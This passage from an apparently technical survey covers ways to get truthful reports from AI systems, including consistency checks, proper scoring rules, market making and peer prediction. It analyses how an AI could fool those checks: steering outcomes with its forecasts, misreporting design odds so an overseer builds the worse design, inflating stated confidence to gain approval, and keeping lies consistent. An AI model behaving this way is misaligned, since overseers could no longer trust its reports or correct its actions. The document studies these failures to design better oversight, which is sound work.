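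In their tests, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. They also tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Its estimate of a player's winning chances sometimes changed by up to 69% when they only rotated or mirrored the board.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts ten different checks on one scale, using a version of the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against an inconsistent forecaster. For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader who sells a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins, collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

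More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between violations and the Brier score was 0.62 for all ten checks together and 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. On questions based on news articles, however, it was −0.36 for the negation check. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit, the forecasts became more consistent only under the rules used for the adjustment, and accuracy did not reliably improve.

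Newer models still have the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, with access to web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on similar checks, but those checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event. A model that considers all the outcomes together can make their probabilities consistent, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked each question separately.

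They also tried several repairs. A violation in this table means that the probabilities don't add up to 100%, and a lower Brier score is better.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 reconciles its own forecasts on instruction | +4.0% | −100% |
| Smallest adjustment that satisfies the rules | −2.8% | −100% |
| A second model, trained for accuracy and consistency, revises the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
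| The same, without the training term for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| The same as the third row, but without seeing GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

GPT-5.1 could make its forecasts perfectly consistent while making them less accurate. The training term for consistency increased consistency but did not measurably improve accuracy, since the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% could be due to chance. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning behind the forecasts.

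The effect of accuracy training on consistency looks more dependable than the reverse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a forecaster on real outcomes cut the guaranteed profit by 15%, although consistency under negation got worse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that this training did not target consistency directly.

### Labels chosen for coherence

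Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use consistency to produce answers instead of testing them. Their method, internal coherence maximization, needs a list of unlabeled claims and a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score

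U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in U. The search starts from a few random labels and adds or revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise U. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

The results came close to training on correct labels. The trained model was 77.0% accurate at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. For claims about common misconceptions, it was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0%. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from human annotators. It identified whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post 79.7% of the time, while people did so about 60% of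 the time.

Wen and colleagues give an example with two claims, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests", and their reversals. If each claim must get the opposite label from its reversal, four sets of labels remain. Two of these sets each follow a single principle, one favoring honesty and correct code and the other favoring lying and hacking. Both are logically consistent, so consistency can't determine which is true. The pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the first because of the text it learned from.

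The method therefore finds the concept that best fits the model's expectations, which may not be the one the developer wants. Without the rule against contradictions, it almost always gave every item the same label on the task about helpful replies. It also did no better than chance on a test Wen and colleagues built in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, a rule they did not tell the model.

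Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found failures that matter more in practice. They tested related methods, including one that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them more by political leaning than by truth. When a character in the prompt endorsed a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct answers, and they warn that without such answers, a failure may stay hidden until it does serious harm.

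### Why honesty is one consistent policy among many

True statements cannot contradict each other, so a model that knows the truth and reports it passes every valid check. To rely on the checks, a developer also needs everything that passes to be true, but false answers can pass too. A forecaster could pick a false claim and answer every question as if it were true. Its probabilities would satisfy all ten rules of Paleka and colleagues, because they would be the right probabilities if the claim were true.

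Much cruder policies also do well. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of their checks. By our own working, it also passes four of the other seven. It fails the remaining three. For example, one check requires the probability of two events together to be 50% × 50%, or 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%.

For one model facing a fixed set of rules, honesty therefore ties with many lies at best, and it can score worse than some of them. If GPT-5.1's forecasts reflected its beliefs, its honest reports broke the rule for opposite events, which answering 50% to every question would have satisfied. Rewarding consistency can thus push a fallible model away from honesty and toward a simple rule. Fluri and colleagues saw a hint of this in GPT-3.5's bail decisions. Making the criminal record worse changed a refusal of bail to an approval for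 only 5% of suspects, probably because the model could apply simple rules to a handful of facts, which is easy to do consistently whether or not the rules are right.

Questioning copies of a model separately recreates the agreement game, in which both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have about a million (2²⁰) possible lists of answers, and two copies that give the same list are in equilibrium whichever list it is. When the questions are related, logic rules out some lists, but never one that describes a possible world. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to an earlier method that rewarded two models for agreeing, and proposes peer prediction instead.

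### Do lies get harder as the questions multiply?

Defenders of consistency checks can reply that a liar has more to keep track of. Fluri and colleagues suggest using the checks to detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. If a liar improvises and has a 1% chance of contradicting itself on each question, it has only a 0.7% chance of answering 500 questions without a contradiction.

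However, an honest model that makes a mistake on 1% of the questions would fail just as often if a single contradiction counted as proof of lying. The developer has to compare contradiction rates instead. If honest models contradict themselves on 5% of questions and liars on 10%, about 290 questions are enough to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If the liars' rate is 6%, it takes about 5,600 questions.

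The difference in rates depends on the lie. Reversing every answer is easy, but the reversed answers contradict each other. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A liar who reverses all three answers says that A is false but "A and B" is true, which is impossible. A more careful liar changes one fact and works out the other answers from it. This takes more work when more answers depend on the fact. A false load limit for a bridge, for example, has to fit with measurements, materials and calculations. The liar can also avoid giving details by claiming not to know.

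Some evidence suggests that current models can keep true answers consistent more easily than false ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, had GPT-5 write both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A very small model, used as a judge, rated the deceptive solutions higher. But when they used the same model to measure how well the solutions in a group predicted each other, the honest ones scored higher. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues started their search from entirely wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search corrected many of them.

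Neither experiment included a liar trained to pass the check. Optimizing for coherence may also lead a model away from the truth even if it doesn't intend to deceive. In early trials, Qiu and colleagues saw a model's answers sometimes collapse into a narrow range, and they suspect these answers were coherent but poor. More capable systems will probably also find it easier to lie consistently. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions, its inconsistencies fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, and greater skill could similarly help a liar stay consistent.

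### Two provers questioned apart

In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced the multi-prover interactive proof, a form of cross-questioning in which consistent lies are impossible. Two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a much weaker verifier of a claim. They may agree on any plan beforehand but cannot communicate during the questioning.

Suppose the provers claim that a certain map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colors of the regions on both sides. It asks the second prover for the color of one of these regions, also picked at random. The provers pass if the first prover's two colors differ and the second prover's answer matches the color the first prover gave for that region.

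If the claim is true, the provers can agree on a valid coloring and always pass. If it is false, their plan still gives the second prover a color for every region, and at least one border must have the same color on both sides. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colors, so at least one of them conflicts with the second prover's planned answer. The verifier asks the second prover about that region with probability at least 1/2.

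With b borders, the verifier therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 1/(2b) in each round. For a map with 100 borders, this is 1 in 200, and 919 rounds catch the lie with 99% probability. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that two provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A single random check of a solution that long would almost never hit an error, so their method encodes the solution in a way that spreads any error widely.

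Advance planning doesn't help the provers because a set of answers that passes every possible check is itself a valid coloring, and so proves the claim. Ordinary cross-questioning lacks this property. If two copies of a model give matching answers about a bridge's steel, welds and load tests, the answers show only that a safe bridge could fit the description. Nothing in the comparison ties them to this particular bridge. Copies of one model don't even need to meet to agree on a story, because they have the same training. (Communication between copies during questioning would undermine the proof about the map as well.)

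Even in the proof, honesty guarantees a win only for the two provers as a team. An honest prover can still fail if its partner answers wrongly or uses a different valid coloring. The team also needs a reason to admit that a claim is false. A developer could offer half the full reward for an admission, which is much better than a 1% chance of earning the full reward by defending a false claim through 919 rounds.

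### Spot checks in the agreement game

Where no computation can tie the answers to the truth, a developer can use questions with known answers. Qiu and colleagues prove a result about how such answers combine with coherence. Let L be the number of bits needed to describe a full list of answers with the help of the pretrained model, so that L is small when the list is coherent. Suppose the developer knows the correct answers to N questions picked at random. With probability 1 − δ, the list's accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

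√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)).

For L = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000. Coherence reduces the number of known answers needed, but with none there is no bound.

That result concerns accuracy. To see the effect on incentives, we can add random checks to the agreement game. The developer checks a fraction s of the items against the truth, and the systems don't know which. A checked item pays a system K if its report is true and 0 if it is false. An unchecked item pays 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. If the other system tells the truth with probability t, the expected rewards per item are

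honesty: sK + (1 − s)t

lying: (1 − s)(1 − t)

Honesty is ahead by sK + (1 − s)(2t − 1). This is smallest when the other system always lies (t = 0), and it is then sK − (1 − s). Honesty is therefore strictly dominant when

s > 1/(1 + K).

If a checked item carries the same reward as any other (K = 1), the developer has to check more than half of the items. With K = 9, just over 10% is enough, and with K = 99, just over 1%. Below the threshold, lying by both systems is still an equilibrium, but the checks reduce how often the other system must tell the truth for honesty to be the better choice. With K = 1 and 20% of items checked, it must do so more than 37.5% of the time.

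Higher stakes make checks rarer but the reward noisier. Suppose the other system always lies, and compare checking 55% of items at K = 1 with checking 11% at K = 9. In both cases, honesty earns 0.1 more per item on average. That advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 400 items in the first case, about 220 of them checked, and after about 3,900 items in the second, about 430 of them checked. A developer who trains on few items may therefore save no checks by raising K.

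The formula also assumes that the system gains nothing else by lying. If each lie is worth an extra g to it, the threshold rises to (1 + g)/(1 + K). With K = 9 and g = 1, the developer has to check more than 20% of the items instead of 10%.

The threshold must also hold separately for every group of items that the system can tell apart. If it can recognize difficult questions and the developer checks only 1% of those, K has to be above 99, however many easy questions the developer checks. If the developer never checks difficult questions, no value of K is enough, because the system can earn the full reward by telling the truth on easy questions and agreeing on lies for the difficult ones. Experiments by Canavan and colleagues suggest that easy questions offer limited protection even when no system is trying to deceive. Combining correct labels for easy questions with coherence on harder ones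 only partly prevented the failures they had found. A developer would do better to thoroughly investigate a random sample of difficult questions, and the sample can be small if K is high.

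## Paying for predictions of outcomes, judges and other agents

Spot checks compare a model's answers with answers the developer already has. If events will later settle a question, the developer can ask for a forecast and score it against the outcome. If no event will settle it, the developer can score a forecast against a judge's final opinion, or score an answer by how well it predicts other models' answers. Only scoring against outcomes makes honesty strictly dominant, and only if the forecast affects nothing but the forecaster's score.

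### Outcomes that no player controls

The Brier score rewards a forecaster for stating its real belief, but not every scoring rule does. Under a simpler rule, the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The table compares expected losses under the two rules for a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.7.

| Stated probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
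|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Plain distance | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Under the simpler rule, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that covers every proper scoring rule. Let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and says so. The rule is strictly proper, meaning that honesty is the only best report, exactly when G is a strictly convex (upward-curving) function and a forecaster who believes q but states r expects

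G(r) + G′(r)(q − r).

This is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at r. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so any report other than q lowers the expected score. For the Brier score, counted as a negative loss, G(q) = q² − q. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

The formula contains the forecaster's belief and its report, but nothing that another player chooses, so honesty is strictly dominant. A rival's report may change what the forecaster believes, but the forecaster still does best by reporting its updated belief.

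However, the incentive to report honestly is weak near the truth. Misstating a belief by d adds only d² to the expected Brier loss, so exaggerating by 10 percentage points adds 0.01. A forecaster will therefore exaggerate by that much if doing so gains it 0.02 elsewhere.

If the developer pays players for beating each other, a player's best report also depends on what the others report. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has probability 0.7, and the one with the better score wins a prize of 1. If both are honest, they tie and each expects 0.5. If one says 0.71 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so it expects 0.7. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Witkowski and others in which winner-take-all prizes push forecasters toward extreme predictions.

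### Forecasts that change the outcome

A proper score also stops rewarding honesty when people react to the forecast. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is honest here if it is still right after publication, meaning f(p) = p. Three forecasts meet this condition: 10%, 60% and 90%.

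None of the accurate forecasts gets the best Brier score. Forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09. If the AI instead announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. The AI could have accurately forecast 10%, but because the score rewards making events predictable, it scores better by overstating a danger that its own forecast creates.

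Smaller effects cause smaller errors. Suppose that the honest forecast is 60% and that each percentage point the forecaster adds raises the true probability by 0.3 points. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier loss to zero gives

p − f(p) = 0.3(p − 0.5),

and the best report is 67.5%, while the true probability becomes 62.25%. The forecaster exaggerates away from 50% because events close to 0% or 100% are easier to predict.

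Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the only honest forecast does not score best. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rules keep the error as small as the designer likes, but their stakes vary so much that a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents for the same accuracy when it is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

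A more promising remedy is to change how the forecaster learns. The developer publishes a forecast, records what happens, trains the forecaster while treating those outcomes as fixed, and repeats. If this process converges, the final forecast is honest. In the bank example, the forecast converges to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. The procedure never rewards the forecaster for steering events. But steering can still raise the forecaster's score, so a model that has learned to maximize its score by reasoning about the effects of its forecasts could go back to doing so.

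### Forecasts about choices

Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. If a forecast of many Covid cases leads to restrictions that prevent them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no restrictions and many cases, every forecast is wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) suggest asking for one forecast per policy. If the forecast affects the number of cases only through policy, the number under a given policy doesn't depend on the forecast, so a correct answer exists.

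Ordinary scoring still doesn't elicit honest forecasts. Suppose an overseer will build whichever of two designs an AI rates more likely to work. Design A has a 60% chance of working and design B has a 10% chance. If the AI is honest, the overseer builds A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. If it says 5% for A and 10% for B, the overseer builds B, and the expected loss is 0.09. The false forecast leads the overseer to build the worse design, and nobody discovers that it was false because A is never built.

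Yiling Chen and co-authors worked out a fix in 2014, which Lovén and colleagues describe. The overseer sometimes builds the lower-rated design at random and weights the loss to compensate. If it does this 5% of the time, it multiplies the loss by 20 in those cases and by 1/0.95 in the rest. The AI's expected loss is then the loss on A plus the loss on B, whichever design it favors. That sum is 0.33 if the AI is honest and 0.63 if it lies about A. Honesty is strictly dominant again, but the overseer has to build a bad design one time in 20, which may be unacceptable if the designs are dangerous.

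Boeken and colleagues offer two other remedies. One rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, which must be measurable, and adds a small proper score. The other replaces the Brier loss, whose expected value is (r − f)² + f(1 − f), where r is the report and f is the probability that results from it. Under the Brier loss, a forecaster gains by steering the outcome because it can shrink the second term. If two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ follow the same forecast, the developer can use (r − y₁)(r − y₂) as the loss instead. On average this equals (r − f)², which is zero for an honest forecast and positive for any other. A single bank run gives no second outcome, but an AI system that does many similar tasks might.

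### Forecasts that win permission

An AI agent may also state its confidence in order to get permission to act. Lovén and colleagues study an overseer who scores the agent's confidence against results and approves an action only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold c. Let v be the value of approval to the agent, measured in units of Brier loss, and p its real confidence. If p is below c, the agent does best by reporting exactly c whenever

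v > (c − p)².

With a threshold of 0.9 and v = 0.1, this covers every p above about 0.58, so when the overseer reads "90%", the agent's real confidence may be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

Honesty isn't dominant in this game, even though no other AI system takes part, because the agent's payoff now depends on what the overseer does with the report. If the overseer approved everything or nothing, the agent would be honest. Replacing the threshold with a gradual approval rule still leads the agent to exaggerate, by about v/2 times the slope of the rule at p.

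Lovén and colleagues call the result a trilemma. If some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold, an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, always report its real confidence and always get approval. It can do any two of these if a safer action that would pass is always available.

The overseer can catch exaggeration by comparing stated confidence with actual success rates, but this takes many tasks. A bound from Lovén and colleagues implies that about 150 tasks are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with a 5% chance of error either way, and about 2,400 are enough for a 5-point one. An agent can also pass this check while hiding which tasks are riskier. If it succeeds 99% of the time on half its tasks and 81% on the other half, it can report 90% on all of them. Its reports then match its overall success rate exactly, and the overseer approves every task, including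 those with an 81% chance of success.

An overseer who knows v can still screen the agent without getting honest reports. If v = 0.0025, an agent will exaggerate its confidence by at most 5 percentage points to get approval, so the overseer can set the threshold at 0.95 to approve only actions in which the agent's real confidence is at least 0.90. This no longer works with v = 0.1, because the threshold would have to be above 1. Lovén and colleagues also propose that the agent that states the confidence should not be the one that gains from acting, which suits a setting with several AI systems.

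### Scoring against a judge's final opinion

Many questions in oversight, such as whether a research plan is sound, never produce an outcome. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed market making for such questions. One model, the forecaster, predicts what a human judge will believe at the end of a discussion. A second model, the adversary, sees the predicted probability and presents an argument, and the forecaster revises its prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops moving. A proper scoring rule then scores the forecaster's predictions against the judge's final opinion, while the adversary gets more reward the further it moves the prediction. The prediction works like a market price, and the adversary like a trader who profits from news that the price does not yet reflect.

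Suppose a claim is false, and the judge initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. A clever argument would raise this to 80%, and a rebuttal would then lower it to 10%. In the equilibrium Hubinger aims for, the forecaster's prediction already accounts for everything the adversary could bring up, so it starts at 10% and no argument changes it. The developer can then use the forecaster by itself to get the probability the judge would have reached after a full discussion.

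The equilibrium guarantees only that opinion. If the adversary cannot find the rebuttal, the judge ends up 80% confident in the claim, and the forecaster does best by predicting 80%. A forecaster that knows the claim is almost certainly false and reports its own belief of 2% has a loss of 0.61, while predicting 80% would give a loss of zero. An obfuscated argument has the same effect, because nobody can show the judge where the flaw is. The score rewards the forecaster for being honest about what the judge will conclude, which is the same as being honest about the question only when a full discussion leads the judge to the truth.

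The adversary's incentive also weakens as the forecaster improves. Once no argument changes the prediction, the adversary gets no reward, like a helper in recursive reward modeling that searches for flaws in work that has none. If the adversary stops looking for rebuttals, the forecaster has less reason to account for them.

The prediction can also influence the final opinion, because the adversary reacts to it. Suppose there is time for only one argument. If the prediction is above 50%, the adversary argues against the claim and the judge ends at 30%. Otherwise, the adversary argues for the claim and the judge ends at 70%. No prediction can be correct, and the best one is 50%, which is 20 points too low. With more turns, the adversary can present both sides whatever the forecaster predicts. Hubinger's design also relies on myopic training, in which the forecaster treats each prediction separately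 and ignores its effect on later arguments.

Real markets have some protection against this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader in a prediction market has little weight, the equilibrium price is close to an honest forecast, because no trader can change events much by moving the price. Market making lacks this protection because a single model sets the whole price.

### Scoring against other models' answers

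Peer prediction needs neither an outcome nor a judge's opinion. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and each pair takes turns in two roles. The source is the model under evaluation, and the target is the model whose answer a third model, the expert, tries to predict. The expert predicts the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source earns

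log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

which is positive if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict. The expert's reward is the sum of the same two logarithms, so it does best by giving its real probabilities. A participant earns nothing as a target, but it does not know which role it is in when it answers.

This repairs a failure of the agreement game. In the earlier example of two systems that were 90% sure of a claim and had signals that were right 80% of the time, a payment for agreement rewarded a system for hiding a signal of "false". The log score gives these expected rewards when the target is honest and the expert knows all the probabilities:

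| Source's signal | Honest report | Reversed report |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.005 | −0.060 |
| "False" | +0.037 | −0.036 |

Honesty is now better for both signals. The expert already expects the target to say "true" 74% of the time, so a source that repeats the common answer adds almost no information. An honest "false" is unusual and raises the expert's probability that the target will also say "false" from 26% to 38%.

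Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, everyone being honest is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. Honesty is an equilibrium because an honest source gives the expert the right probabilities for the target's answer, and those probabilities earn the highest logarithmic score on average. The proof that no other equilibrium does better uses the fact that altering either of two answers without new information cannot make them more informative about each other.

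They call the method incentive compatible and resistant to deception, but they prove something weaker than dominance. If the target reverses its signal and the expert still expects honest answers, a source with the signal "true" earns −0.13 on average by being honest and +0.27 by reporting "false".

The theorem rules out dishonest equilibria that pay more than the honest one, but not those that pay the same. For example, if all the participants reverse their answers and the experts come to expect it, the answers predict each other exactly as well as before, and everybody earns the same.

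Models with different training may not share prior beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues have a second theorem for that case. If the numbers of participants and experts are both large enough, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, with a possible gain of at most ε from deviating. The required number is

16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ),

where I limits how informative one answer can be about another, L limits how much the priors differ, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Free-form answers push it higher, though slowly, because |A| is inside the logarithm.

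### Peer prediction on language models

The main training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and this recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

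The experiment had four participants and one expert, far from the numbers in the second theorem. The training also used only the ranking of the scores, whereas the theorems are about a model that maximizes the score itself. The result is therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorems do not explain why it worked here.

The most surprising finding is that small experts often do better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues ran two copies of a model, one with instructions to be honest and one to deceive, and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

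| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from a witness. A weaker juror has to rely on the testimony, which helps a lot if it is honest and does a lot of damage if it isn't. The 3-billion-parameter expert's worse-than-chance result doesn't fit a smooth trend. A developer would first need to test each expert on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

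The pattern is clearer for correct answers. The correlation between peer scores and correctness fell from 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert to −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With an ordinary AI judge, the correlation rose from −0.02 to 0.19 and 0.24 at the same sizes. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no result tend to be low. When Qiu and colleagues compared averages by subject, the correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

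Honest answers might also score well only because they resemble each other and most participants were honest. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Small experts kept their advantage in this test, and also against a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. But when at least half the participants are deceptive, the scores can favor deception.

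### When the designer knows what each agent believes

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control what agents do as well as what they report. In their example with two agents, a state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents have type H. If it is 0, one has type H and the other has type L, and each agent is equally likely to be the one with type L. Each knows only its own type. The user wants both agents to take the action that matches the state, but the agents prefer action 1 whatever the state.

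An agent of type H thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, while an agent of type L is certain that the other is H. The designer knows this, so it can treat a report of "H" as the forecast "2/3 H, 1/3 L" and a report of "L" as the forecast "certainly H". It then scores the forecast against the other agent's report, using a quadratic rule like the Brier score.

| True type | Expected score for reporting H | Expected score for reporting L |
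|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 7/9 | 1 |

Honesty is better by 2/9 for both types. The designer can multiply the score by a number large enough to outweigh anything an agent would gain from lying. A separate term cancels the agent's preference for action 1, and an unlimited penalty rules out every action except the one indicated by the reports. The user then always gets the right action.

The method requires different types to have different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer to know those beliefs. In Qiu and colleagues' scheme, the expert model supplies the probabilities instead.

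The table assumes that the other agent is honest. Suppose instead that the second agent always reports L. Then reporting H earns the first agent 1/9 and reporting L earns it −1, so it always reports H. If the first agent always reports H, reporting L earns the second agent 1 and reporting H earns it 7/9, so it always reports L. These two strategies form another equilibrium, in which the reports carry no information. The designer always concludes that the state is 0, and the user gets the right action only half the time. Multiplying the score also strengthens this equilibrium.

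### A payment that makes truth dominant over many tasks

The peer prediction method in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) does give a form of dominance. It pays agents based on their answers to many similar questions together. For two agents and yes-or-no questions, the designer makes a 2 × 2 table of how often each combination of answers occurs. The payment depends on the table's determinant, which is the product of the two diagonal cells minus the product of the other two.

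Suppose honest answers have these probabilities:

| | Second: yes | Second: no |
|---|---|---|
| First: yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First: no | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The determinant is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If the first agent reverses its answer 20% of the time at random, the diagonal cells fall to 0.34 and the others rise to 0.16, so the determinant is 0.09. If the agent always says yes, its "no" row is all zeros and the determinant is 0. The expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, so reversing 20% of the answers cuts the payment by 64%.

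To see why honesty is best whatever the other agent does, let U be the table that results when the first agent is honest and the second follows any strategy at all. If the first agent then follows a reporting rule T, a matrix that gives the probability of each report for each honest answer, the new table is TU. Determinants multiply, so

(det TU)² = (det T)² (det U)².

The second agent's behavior affects only det U, which the first agent cannot change. The first agent controls only det T, which lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 for honest reporting. So lying never earns the first agent a higher payment than honesty, whatever the second agent does.

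The designer never sees the true probabilities, but four questions are enough to compute an unbiased payment. The designer splits them into two pairs, makes a table of counts for each pair, and multiplies the tables' determinants. In the example, an honest agent expects 0.09 for each set of four questions, and one that reverses 20% of its answers expects 0.032. A single payment is very noisy, since it is 0 about 88% of the time and occasionally −1. The gap between the two agents' average payments reaches twice its standard error only after about 225 sets, or 900 questions.

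A later paper, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), defines *dominantly truthful* by two conditions. Honesty must maximize an agent's expected payment whatever the others do, and if the others are honest, it must earn strictly more in expectation than uninformative reports. The second condition rules out a flat fee for everyone, which would meet the first.

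Honesty still ties with other strategies in two cases. If the second agent answers at random, all four cells of the table are 0.25, the determinant is 0, and every strategy of the first agent earns nothing. Both agents answering at random is therefore an equilibrium. If the first agent always reverses its answers, det T is −1, its square is 1, and the agent earns the same as it would by being honest, whatever its partner does. The payment rewards informative reports but doesn't distinguish honest answers from reversed ones. Spot checks on a few questions with known answers would usually show which the agent is giving.

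### What the determinant cannot do

The proof assumes that an agent's report on a question depends only on its honest answer to that question, that the agent uses the same reporting rule throughout, and that the questions all look alike beforehand. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) reports a new result that relaxes part of this. Honesty remains a best reply even if an agent can look at all the questions together when choosing its reports, as long as the other agents apply the same rule to each question separately.

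The assumption about honest answers matters more for AI systems, because they can base their reports on something else. Suppose one agent says yes whenever the question has an even number of words. An honest partner then earns nothing, while a partner that also counts words gets a determinant of 0.25 and is paid almost three times as much as two honest agents. Honesty is dominant only among the strategies in the model, which don't include counting words.

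The mechanism also works badly when there are many possible answers. It needs 2n questions for n possible answers, and Kong proves that no scheme of this type can use fewer. Ratings from one to five therefore need ten questions per set. If two agents agree on 80% of such ratings and their disagreements are spread evenly, the expected payment for a set is about 0.00015, roughly 1/600 of that in the yes-or-no example. The designer can scale up the payment, but the noise grows by the same factor. If one agent rates films from one to five and the other only says yes or no, the expected payment of the agent with five options is always zero. The mechanism cannot handle free-form answers unless the designer first reduces them to a few categories, whereas the log score of Qiu and colleagues handles them directly.

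### Peer Elicitation Games

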